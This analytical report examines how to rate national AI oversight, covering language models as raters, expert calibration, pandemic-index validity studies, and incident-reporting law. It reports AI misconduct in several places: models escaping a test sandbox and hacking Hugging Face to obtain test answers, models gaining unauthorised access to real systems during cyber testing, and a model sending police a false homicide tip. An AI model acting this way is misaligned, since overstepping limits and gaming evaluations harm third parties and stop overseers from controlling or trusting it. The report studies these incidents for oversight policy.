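Llama 4 Maverick was the least accurate model but the second most consistent, so getting the same answer twice from a model is almost no evidence that the answer is true.

Many of these questions were hard. Few human experts could recall a country's patent count for 2013 either, but an expert would usually say so. The models did best on regulation, with 42% correct, partly because one of the questions only asked whether a country had published a national AI strategy. They did worst on computing power and model size, with 1.8% correct. A rating that reported oversight alongside danger would need the compute and model-size figures, so its staff should look them up.

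### Models that gather the evidence

Models can also look things up. V-Dem's experts don't record the evidence behind their scores, so Maerz and Weidmann, in *Improving V-Dem Coding Transparency with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, propose that a model with web access assemble background information, with references, for each country-year and question. Human coders would then check the information and rank it by importance. Their pilot uses version 16 of V-Dem's data and questions whose answers depend on events. It also has the model suggest scores, which they compare with the experts'. They plan to follow it with an experiment within the coding for version 17.

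Having models give coders statements with references seems a better use of them than having them score countries from memory. A false statement with a reference is easy to catch, because the coder can open the source. Models would also help a panel of outsiders who score every jurisdiction, because they can read documents in languages the panelists don't know. Coders with little time might skip the checking, though, so staff should verify the references first.

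One of the proposal's two dangers for AI oversight is a bias towards governments that publish a lot, since experts might give higher ratings to countries with longer files. The instructions should tell experts to also use what they know from other sources.

The other danger is that one mistaken file would mislead the whole panel. A team could reduce this risk by having models from different developers prepare separate files on each country and giving each version to half the panel. If the halves disagreed about a country, staff would know to check its files. Experts should also give their own scores before they see any that a model suggests, or the rating would have the same weakness as Rost's.

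### Models as raters

A language model could still serve as a rater alongside the human experts. V-Dem's IRT model would estimate the language model's four thresholds and its reliability, β, from its answers, as it does for each expert. Weidmann and colleagues raise the possibility of using a similar model to combine the scores of several language models.

The IRT model could correct for a language model that is always too strict or too lenient by subtracting the shift in its thresholds. In the earlier examples, the invented country has a true level of 0.75 and a typical expert has thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. For that country, a rater with β = 1 whose answers averaged 0.28 too low, like GPT-4o's, would have thresholds about 0.3 higher than the typical expert's. If the rater's answers averaged 0.5 too high, like Llama's, its thresholds would be about 0.6 lower.

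Language models can also score every country and every year, which few human experts can do. If a model applied the same standard to all of them, its scores would link the national groups of experts and show which groups were strict.

But the evidence suggests that models don't apply the same standard to every country. GPT-4o's answers were closer to the experts' than Llama's were for El Salvador, but for Niger, Llama's were very close and GPT-4o's were too low on nearly every question Weidmann and colleagues examined. A single set of thresholds can't correct a rater that is strict about Niger and accurate about El Salvador, and a link built on that rater would distort the comparison between the two countries.

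V-Dem's priors group experts' thresholds by country, but a language model belongs to no country. Language models would need their own group with a wider prior, and they would have to score the same vignettes as the human experts so that the two groups' standards could be compared. The vignettes should stay unpublished, or later models may be trained on them.

Replacing a model with a newer version would cause the same problem as turnover among human experts. A team could avoid this by keeping one open-weight model for several years and running it on new documents. Such a model might also help detect drift in the human experts' standards, because the model would not change.

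### Why twenty copies are not twenty raters

Entering repeated runs of one model as separate raters is cheap, but it could make the rating worse than using no model at all.

Suppose five independent experts and 20 runs of one language model score a country, all with β = 1. The IRT model would treat them as 25 independent raters and give a standard deviation of 1/√26, or 0.20. But if the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the runs' summed errors is 20 + (20 × 19 × 0.9), or 362, rather than the 20 implied by independence. The true variance of the estimate is then (1 + 5 + 362)/26², or 0.54, which gives a standard deviation of 0.74. With the five experts alone, the standard deviation would be 0.41.

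In practice it could be worse, because the runs' agreement would raise their estimated reliability and weight, and lower those of human experts who disagreed with them. Each model should therefore enter once, with its most common or average answer. Asking the question in another language doesn't create a new rater either. Songhori (2026), in *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, had four models score the power of the state and of civil society in 12 countries, and repeated this for five of them in the country's own language. The scores typically changed by only 0.3 to 0.5 on a ten-point scale.

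Using different models is better, but they are often related. Developers release several models built from the same base, and some train new models on text that older ones wrote. Outsiders can't always tell whether two models are related. JEV's developer says the model's training data are entirely synthetic, and Denney and DiGiuseppe could not establish whether JEV derives from another company's model.

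Songhori tested four models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. Their agreement on how countries had changed was about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Songhori warns that such agreement can come from a shared bias. Even models from separate developers share much of their training text.

In another of Denney and DiGiuseppe's tests, seven models compared pairs of survey answers to decide which showed more knowledge of economics. Each model agreed with the majority of the others in 87% to 95% of cases, but with knowledgeable human judges in only 74% to 82%. Some of that gap arises because individual people are inconsistent, and the rest probably arises because the models make the same mistakes.

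An IRT model could allow for this by adding an error that all the language models share:

perception = z + shared model error + the rater's own error

The human scores would then set the overall level, and a tenth language model would add little once nine had agreed. With a small panel, though, the data could hardly separate the language models' shared error from the experts' errors. It would be simpler to leave the language models' scores out of the main score and publish them beside it. Staff could then recheck the countries where the two differ widely.

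### When a developer's model scores the developer's regulator

When language models do the rating, AI oversight raises a conflict of interest that democracy doesn't. If GPT-6 scored the United States, a company's product would be rating the government that regulates the company. Like its employees, the developer could gain from a high score, but it could also gain from a low one if it wanted to discredit a regulator. The scores could be biased without anyone at the company intending it. For example, a model might learn a flattering account of voluntary testing because its developer had written so much of the text on the subject.

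No study seems to have tested whether models rate their developers' regulators differently, but there is evidence of bias towards developers' home countries. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom in 180 countries. Five of the six rated their developer's country more favourably than their treatment of other countries would predict. The effect was strong for the Chinese model Qwen (coefficient 9.2) and weak for the French model Mistral (2.3). Two models from elsewhere, Gemini and Falcon, were biased against China.

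Press freedom is close to the subject here, since it also concerns how a government treats organisations that might embarrass it. However, *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) tested models from several of the countries involved in the historical conflicts it asked about and found a bias towards the United States, so the pattern isn't simply one of models favouring their developer's country. In one test in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026), every model picked China as the uncooperative country more often than an unbiased baseline would, and nearly always picked the United Kingdom less often. If models from different developers all lean the same way on China and Britain, averaging their ratings won't correct a comparison of the two countries.

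Hung's second audit found no difference in overall error rates between Chinese and Western models. However, it tested factual accuracy, and a model that is as accurate as others about patents can still be generous in its judgments.

The IRT model fits a single shift for each rater, so it can't correct a language model's bias toward its home jurisdiction, just as it can't correct GPT-4o on Niger. Suppose a language model scores nine foreign jurisdictions 0.2 lower than the human panel does, and its home jurisdiction 0.3 higher. The single shift that best fits all ten is −0.15, and correcting for it would leave the home score 0.45 too high.

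Barring each model from scoring the jurisdiction where its developer is based wouldn't go far enough, because the EU's rules apply to American and Chinese developers that sell there, and the UK's AI Security Institute tests models from companies based abroad. A rule that also covered these cases would bar nearly every leading model from scoring the United States, the EU and Britain, and leave them to score countries with little oversight to rate.

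Researchers could easily test for this bias directly. They could write vignettes about a regulator and a company and change only the names, so that the same facts concerned Anthropic and the US government in one version and Alibaba and the Chinese government in the other. If Claude scored the American version higher and Qwen the Chinese one, that would show the bias. Running hundreds of vignettes would cost little, and would let researchers detect a much smaller bias than they could with 12 human experts. However, a model might recognise the test, and vignettes can't show whether it has learned a one-sided account of what the real regulator did.

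## How can a rating be checked when no catastrophe has happened?

Comparing experts with each other, or with language models, can show that they disagree, but showing which of them is right takes evidence from outside the panel. The most natural test would be whether countries with high scores have fewer catastrophes, but that would require many catastrophes, and frontier AI has not caused one yet.

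### Too few countries and too few years

Suppose six jurisdictions have each had an oversight regime for four years, giving 24 country-years without a catastrophe. If each country-year has the same independent risk p, the chance of no catastrophe is (1 − p)²⁴, which equals 0.05 when p is 0.117. So the record rules out, with 95% confidence, only annual risks above about 12% per country. A 10% annual risk would be alarming, but this record can't exclude it.

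If the true risk is 1% a year, the chance of seeing at least one catastrophe in n country-years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% when n is about 300. Six regimes would take fifty years to accumulate that many.

Telling strong oversight from weak by counting catastrophes could take centuries. If strong oversight halves the annual risk of catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of 24 country-years without one is 79% under strong oversight and 62% under weak oversight, so such a record is only weak evidence of strong oversight. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 country-years of each kind, which would mean observing six regimes for more than 750 years.

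Waiting for more evidence wouldn't help much, because the technology would change in the meantime. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, point out that historical evidence on many AI risks is limited and the models keep changing, so the usual estimates of likelihood and severity are hard to make with confidence.

A catastrophe may also strike a country other than the one whose oversight failed. If a developer in one country released a model that helped attackers spread a pathogen in another, the death toll would make the second country's oversight look worse. Researchers would have to trace the event to the regime that should have prevented it, and several regimes might share the blame, including that of the country where the attackers lived. A global catastrophe would hit all six jurisdictions but would still give researchers only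 one event to check the ratings against.

### Five other kinds of check

The first check is whether the questions cover the whole concept (content validity). Staff can do this before any expert has scored a country, by taking past failures and identifying which question would have caught each one. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) describes one such failure. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The specimen question about sight would have missed this because it covers what officials know about a model before its release, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on the market. The part of the rating on incident reporting would cover what happened afterwards,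 but no part covers whether officials know how a company uses its released models internally.

Separate measures of the same thing should also agree (convergent validity). Coppedge and colleagues report that V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index correlates at 0.85 with Polity's combined score and at 0.90 with Freedom House's rating of political rights. They see limited value in this check because they have doubts about the standard indices and few of those measure quite the same thing as V-Dem's. The three indices could also share an error, since Freedom House relies on analysts' judgments too.

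V-Dem's team also compares its new estimates with the previous version every year and looks for mistakes or signs of bias (face validity). This should catch a scale that someone entered backwards, but people look hardest at results that surprise them. Reviewers of an AI rating would recheck a score that put Britain below a country with no testing at all, but they might not recheck one that was slightly too high.

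AI oversight has no equivalent of Polity, and the existing AI indices correlate only weakly with each other. A better comparison might come from people outside the panel who deal with several regimes, such as developers' employees who submit models for testing in more than one country. They have their own interests, but these differ from those of academics and campaigners, so their agreement with the panel would be some evidence that its ratings are accurate.

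A rating should also differ from measures of other things, such as national wealth or the general quality of government (discriminant validity). Some correlation is natural, because a well-run state will usually run its AI agency well. But if income predicted the scores almost perfectly, the ratings would add little information, and the experts might have scored each country's reputation instead of its oversight. One check is whether the experts gave low scores to countries that should break the pattern, such as a rich, well-governed one that has never tested an AI model.

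Finally, a good rating should predict events that happen after its publication (predictive validity). The events must come later because experts who have just read about a country's failures will give it a low score whether or not they could have foreseen them. Catastrophes are too rare for this test, but smaller events may be common enough. Pandemic preparedness is the closest field in which researchers have been able to run it on a large scale.

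### The pandemic test

In October 2019, months before COVID-19 appeared, the Global Health Security (GHS) Index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. It relies on publicly available information, so it is closer to document-based scoring than to expert coding.

Scores on the index had already been found to track deaths from ordinary disease. According to New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC), the share of deaths caused by communicable diseases was 4.8% lower for every 10 additional points on the 2019 index.

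Two ratings can agree closely without either predicting the outcome, as happened early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared deaths per million in the first half of 2020 with two preparedness measures, the GHS Index and the World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation. The two measures had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, but their correlations with deaths were 0.31 and 0.37, so countries rated as better prepared tended to have somewhat more deaths.

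The result also depended on the date of measurement. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that across the major EU countries and the UK, the correlation between the index and deaths per head was 0.52 early in the pandemic. It had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that higher-scoring countries tended to have fewer deaths per head.

Prepared countries looked worse than they were partly because they tend to be richer and have older populations, and COVID-19 mostly kills old people. They also count their dead more thoroughly. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse in COVID-19* that the paradox came largely from misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

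In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) used estimates for 177 countries up to September 2021 that correct for under-reporting. They standardised infection rates for factors such as climate and population density, and death rates among the infected for factors such as age and smoking. Age alone explained 47% of the variation in death rates among the infected. After these adjustments, none of the 12 preparedness measures had a meaningful relationship with either outcome. Trust in government, trust in other people and low corruption were associated with fewer infections.

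Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They studied 183 countries using excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected in normal times and don't depend on doctors identifying the virus. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number of deaths it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate.

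The correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before the adjustment for age and −0.39 after it, and a relationship remained when the researchers allowed for income. The results were nearly identical with the 2019 edition of the index, which nobody could have revised in light of the pandemic. But the relationship disappeared when the researchers replaced their main estimates of excess deaths, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, with those from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*. Isaac also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index, though the team published the unfavourable results too.

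Their correlations for the separate parts of the index are worth a look:

| Part of the 2021 index | Correlation with age-adjusted excess deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Whole index | −0.39 |
| Response to outbreaks | −0.34 |
| Detection of outbreaks | −0.26 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Real-time surveillance and reporting | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operation | −0.03 |

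General quality of government was more closely related to deaths than the whole index was, and several measures specific to outbreaks had almost no relationship with deaths. One would expect this if the index mainly measured how well a state functions.

In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) also found that higher scores went with fewer excess deaths across 59 countries in 2020 and 2021. When they analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the relationship weakened and in most years was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that such indices may indicate broad capacity better than they predict deaths among similar countries. With only 59 countries, the study could have missed some real relationships within the two groups.

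The United States is the most awkward case. It had the highest score in the world, but a 2023 study by Ledesma and colleagues ranked it only 41st among 57 high-income countries, counting from the lowest age-adjusted excess deaths. The country had the capacities, but the government didn't use them well. Ledesma and colleagues blame state governments that followed different strategies, rules that delayed testing equipment, and mixed public messages.

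Later research described by the PHCC found that the index strongly predicted lower age-adjusted excess deaths in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with these deaths in island countries, where closing the border is easier.

Together, the studies suggest that the index gave some information about which countries would cope, but that a measure of general government quality would have given most of it too. The index was not much use for distinguishing among rich countries.

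### What carries over to AI

Anyone testing an AI oversight rating would face the same problems with much less data. Even with an optimistic sample of ten jurisdictions, a correlation has to exceed 0.63 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a test would usually miss a relationship as strong as the −0.39 above. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 50 jurisdictions.

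Researchers would also need to adjust for exposure. A country with five frontier developers will have more incidents than a country with none, just as countries with older populations had more deaths in the pandemic. Researchers would also lack the most useful tool from the pandemic studies, which was comparing total deaths with those of earlier years, because AI incidents have no such baseline.

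The dispute over whether pandemic preparedness ratings predicted deaths lasted for years, partly because the answer changed with the date, the source of the death estimates and the group of countries. The team behind an AI rating could avoid some of this by publishing its test in advance, including which events will count, over what period, and how it will adjust for the number of developers. Otherwise, supporters and critics will each find an analysis that suits them.

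A rating's success at predicting small events is weak evidence that it will predict large ones. The GHS Index predicted deaths from ordinary disease but was less successful at predicting outcomes in a pandemic. Similarly, an AI agency that handles minor incidents well might still fail to act when a minister has to stop the release of a very profitable model.

### Why better oversight can mean more incidents

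The number of reported AI incidents, which databases already collect, can be a misleading check on a rating. It depends both on how many incidents happen and on how many of them people notice and report. Suppose a country has ten incidents in a year and two reach the authorities. The government then introduces a reporting duty and protects whistleblowers. The next year there are five incidents and four reach the authorities, so reports double even though incidents halve.

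The pandemic provides good evidence that better-prepared countries record more of their infections and deaths. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, compared reported infections and deaths with estimates of the true numbers. High-income countries recorded 28% of their infections and 75% of their deaths, while sub-Saharan Africa recorded 0.45% and 9%. After allowing for income, a score 10% higher on the GHS Index (55 instead of 50, say) was associated with a 15% increase in the share of infections recorded and an 11% increase in the share of deaths recorded. Once they corrected for incomplete recording, the same difference in score was associated with 13.5% fewer infections in the first 100 days.

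Anthropic's disclosures in 2026 show the same problem in AI. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI, Anthropic searched more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search, of 481 million transcripts, brought the total to four cases. A company that had not searched would have reported no cases. A rating that deducted points for each incident, as the Global Index for AI Safety does, would therefore have penalised the United States because one of its developers searched more thoroughly.

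Comparing two independent sources can show roughly how many incidents are missing from the record. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose companies report eight incidents, journalists and outside researchers find five, and four appear on both lists. The companies reported four of the five incidents that outsiders found, or 80%. If they also reported 80% of all incidents, the total is 8/0.8, or ten.

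The method fails if the sources aren't independent. For example, if journalists mostly write about what companies announce, the lists will overlap too much and the estimated total will be too low. With numbers this small, the estimate is also very imprecise. But the share of incidents that companies report is a much better measure of oversight than the number of reports.

### Delays, enforcement and exercises

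Ratings could also be checked against how long it takes to notify the people affected by an incident. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. A regime that cut this delay to a week would be better.

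Those 81 days combine the time the company took to discover the incident and the time it then took to tell the police. A reporting law can shorten the second delay directly, but it can shorten the first only by making companies look for incidents, so a rating should record the two separately. Average delays can also mislead, because they leave out incidents that nobody discovers. If a company searched its old records and reported an incident from two years earlier, its average delay would rise even though its behaviour had improved. The share of incidents that a company reports within, say, 15 days of finding them would be a safer measure.

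The 81-day delay is also as much evidence about Anthropic as about American oversight, because the company told the police itself. If most incidents in a country come from two or three developers, a policy change at one of them could greatly alter the national figure.

Enforcement has the opposite problem from incidents, in that there is too little of it to count. The share of known violations that led to action, and the speed of that action, are better measures than the number of orders, but they would still rest on a handful of cases per country at best. They would also overlap with the experts' scores, since experts would look at past enforcement to judge a government's willingness to use its powers. For a real test, researchers would have to compare one year's scores with enforcement in later years.

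Exercises are probably the most promising source of evidence, because governments can hold them as often as they like. An exercise might begin with a caller telling the agency that a company has found dangerous capabilities in a model it is about to release. Observers would record how long officials took to reach someone who could interpret the test results, and whether anyone knew which law allowed them to delay the release. Every jurisdiction could face the same scenario, so the results would be easier to compare than those of real incidents.

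The GHS Index's indicator for exercising response plans had only a weak relationship with pandemic deaths, which suggests that an AI rating should give points for how officials performed in an exercise, not for having held one. Unannounced exercises would be harder to rehearse for, but few governments would let outsiders run them and publish the results, and those that expected to do badly would be the most likely to refuse. No exercise can show whether a government would stand up to one of its most valuable companies, since nobody loses money in an exercise.

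### Testing the experts instead

If researchers can't test the ratings, they may be able to test the experts who gave them. The best-known method is Roger Cooke's classical model, which Colson and Cooke (2018) describe in *Expert Elicitation*.

Experts answer two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones that matter, and nobody can look up their answers. The calibration questions come from the same field, but the researchers know the answers or will soon learn them. For each question, an expert gives the three values that the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

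Each expert can be tested by comparing their 90% ranges with the true answers. The truth should fall outside the range on about one question in ten. If an expert's ranges are honest and accurate, it will fall outside on three or more of ten questions only 7% of the time, and on five or more only 0.2% of the time.

The full score uses all four intervals that the three numbers create. The truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If pᵢ are these expected shares, sᵢ the shares that occurred and N the number of questions, then

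statistical accuracy = P(χ² > 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

where χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The result is roughly the probability that an accurate expert would do this badly by chance. Suppose the true answers to ten questions fall in one expert's four intervals 1, 4, 4 and 1 times, and in another's 3, 3, 2 and 2 times. The first expert scores 0.83 and the second 0.014.

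The method then multiplies accuracy by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Information scores typically differ between experts by a factor of about three, while accuracy scores can differ by factors of thousands, so accuracy mostly determines the weights. Even if the second expert's information score were three times as high as the first's, the first would get 95% of the weight. Experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight.

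### Does weighting work?

Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies in which 320 established specialists had answered between 7 and 17 calibration questions. Only 87 of them scored above 0.05 for accuracy, and more than half scored below 0.005. Colson and Cooke also cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of each other matched experience and publications but not performance. The organizers of an AI rating would almost certainly recruit experts by reputation, which gives little assurance that the panel is accurate.

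Early tests of Cooke's weights were weak. In one comparison, they beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis using Bayesian Inference* (2022) points out that the researchers had used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, and had judged the results with the method's own score.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used data from 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. They weighted the experts by their performance on about 80% of the questions in each study, then tested the weights on the rest. These weights did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Cooke is not a neutral judge of his own method, but the data are public.

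The gain from performance weights came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, average accuracy was slightly worse with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54). Much of the benefit seems to come from asking experts about their uncertainty. Averaging their middle values gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. Experts on AI oversight could divide 100% among the five answers to a question instead of picking one, and this would need no calibration questions.

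There are good reasons not to copy the weights directly. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* notes that the evidence for them comes from measurable quantities, such as a number of infections, rather than the probabilities of events. Answers on a scale from 0 to 4 are even less like what Cooke tested.

The weights also tend to be concentrated on very few experts. In 15 of the 33 studies, one version of the method gave all the weight to a single expert. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found similar concentration in simulations with eight experts, where the weights were equivalent to relying on between 1.2 and 1.5 of them. This may be acceptable for estimating fish catches, but in a rating of governments, one or two people would decide how the United States compared with China, and readers would want to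 know how those people were funded.

### Calibration questions for AI oversight

General knowledge won't do, because Colson and Cooke report that experts do no better than other people on such questions, and that the results don't predict how well they judge their own subject. They recommend forthcoming reports, unpublished data and unusual breakdowns of existing data. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food to the Burden of Disease*, which used the method for foodborne illness, describes the ideal question as one whose answer nobody knows yet but will learn later. For AI oversight, these might work:

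| Question for the experts | Source of the answer |
|---|---|
| How many models will the UK AI Security Institute's next report on its tests cover? | The report |
| How many formal requests for information will the European Commission send to developers of general-purpose models next year? | A published figure, or one the Commission agrees to release |
| What share of the incidents that developers report next year will they report within 15 days of discovery? | Agencies' records |
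| How many technical staff will a given agency have at the end of next year? | Budget documents |
| On how many models did an agency finish its tests before release last year? | The agency, in confidence |

The last question is the most relevant to the rating, because it tests whether experts know about unpublished practice. Scoring it depends on agencies giving honest figures. The most secretive agencies would probably give none, so calibration would work best for the countries where experts are least needed.

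Another difficulty is that an agency's employees would know how many people work there, so asking them would measure their access to information rather than their judgment. They could skip questions about their own agency, but that would leave fewer answers to judge them by.

The questions would also depend on one another. If the British government unexpectedly cut the budget of its institute, an expert might be wrong about the institute's staff, tests and reports, and the method would count that one surprise as three mistakes. The 2026 simulations show that this kind of dependence lowers the scores of well-calibrated experts. Ten questions would therefore have to cover many agencies and subjects, which is hard when only a few agencies exist.

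A small panel could use calibration scores more cautiously than Cooke does, by letting them inform the model's starting assumption about each expert's reliability. An expert with a good record would then keep more influence when they disagreed with the rest. V-Dem's model would otherwise give too little weight to the one expert who knows that an agency ignored a warning. The team could also check old ratings whenever an inquiry, a court case or a leak revealed what an agency had really known. There would be few such cases, but they would test the experts on the exact questions they had answered.

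## Which method answers which question better?

Expert panels are hard to recruit and test, so a rating should use one only for questions that documents can't answer. Three questions help show which those are. Must frontier developers report serious incidents to the state? Would the state learn of an incident in time? Could it stop a dangerous release?

An incident in the summer of 2026 is a useful test case for the first two. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), agents built on the models exploited an unknown software flaw, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.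 Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible.

### Must developers report serious incidents?

The EU has the clearest incident-reporting rule. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the Act's term for the most capable ones) to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

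The United States has no federal incident-reporting duty for frontier developers, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states with such laws. California's law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report, and the law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China's 2023 measures on generative AI services require providers to report illegal content, and its cybersecurity rules set deadlines of hours for reporting serious network incidents. Britain has no frontier AI statute and does not require these reports.

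| Jurisdiction | What a document scorer would record | What an expert would have to judge | Where they would part |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, for the most capable models | Whether a given incident counts as serious | On borderline incidents |
| United States | No federally, yes in three states | Whether the states' definition covers the incidents that matter | On almost every incident without injuries |
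| China | Yes, for illegal content and network incidents | Whether the rules reach a model that escapes its developer's control | On incidents that harm no Chinese network |
| UK | No | Almost nothing | Hardly at all |

The OpenAI incident shows why a yes answer can mislead. All three state laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, and three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, according to Arnold and Llerena. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the incident may well meet some of these conditions but doubt that it meets them all. A California official told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco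 news site.

Even lawyers who read the same text can disagree. OpenAI reported the hack to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The title of Hennis (2026), *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that this one may not have been reportable either. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. The hack killed nobody, so the answer probably depends on what counts as serious harm to property.

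Scoring documents is still the right method for this question, but the scorer should check more than whether a duty exists. A team could write ten short descriptions of incidents, including one like OpenAI's, and have several lawyers decide which ones each law would cover. Laws that covered more incidents would score higher, and the lawyers' disagreements would show where the wording is vague. This requires a small amount of expert coding, but the experts would be judging a text that anyone can read.

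### Would the state learn of an incident in time?

In rating European oversight of the OpenAI incident, when officials first learned of it matters more than whether the company filed a report. OpenAI did file one, so a scorer could easily record the incident as a success. But according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, Brando Benifei, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

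OpenAI may not have known about the intrusion in time. According to KQED, a public broadcaster, Hugging Face detected it and shut it down days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. OpenAI let outside investigators examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. A scorer who awards points for an independent investigation would award them here, even though the investigation did not cover what OpenAI knew and when.

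Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has had much stronger powers to gather information. It can demand documents and evaluate models, and 高 describes new channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. A scorer should count these published facts about practice, but they don't show whether officials learned anything new from the answers.

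California requires developers to send its emergency services office, Cal OES, incident reports and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office receives these confidentially. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, bars the office from including anything in its own reports that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A scorer will therefore see that the submissions exist but little of what is in them.

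| Jurisdiction | What a document scorer would record | What an expert would have to judge | Where they would part |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Powers to demand documents and test models, first requests sent | Whether officials would hear of an incident before the public does | If officials rely on what companies volunteer |
| United States | State reporting duties, voluntary federal vetting | What federal officials learn in private | Probably most, since much of the federal system is unpublished |
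| China | Short reporting deadlines | Whether companies and local officials pass on bad news | If reports are late or incomplete |
| UK | Published tests of more than 30 models | Whether developers also volunteer incidents from internal use | If access for testing doesn't extend to incidents |

Expert judgment has its greatest advantage in rating the United States. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for vetting advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). As of mid-October, the government still had not published the framework, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Scorers can't give points for rules they can't read, but a score of zero would also be wrong because the rules exist.

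Large developers have also promised to allow independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a September accord between the White House and six companies that calls for them. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). For this question, it matters most whether the auditors will tell the government what they find.

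### Could the state stop a dangerous release?

On paper, the EU is strong here too. The Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers are four months old, so experts would have to judge whether the Commission would use them against a large American company. And although the Commission can keep a model off the European market, it can't stop someone elsewhere from using the model to attack Europe.

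The United States has much less law but has already acted. In June, the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to take two models offline. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic offer one of them to a small group of partners, and O'Brien reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models (the story also ran in ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. Experts would have to judge how much of this is real control, and whether a government that acted over cyberattacks would also act over something like a model that resists shutdown.

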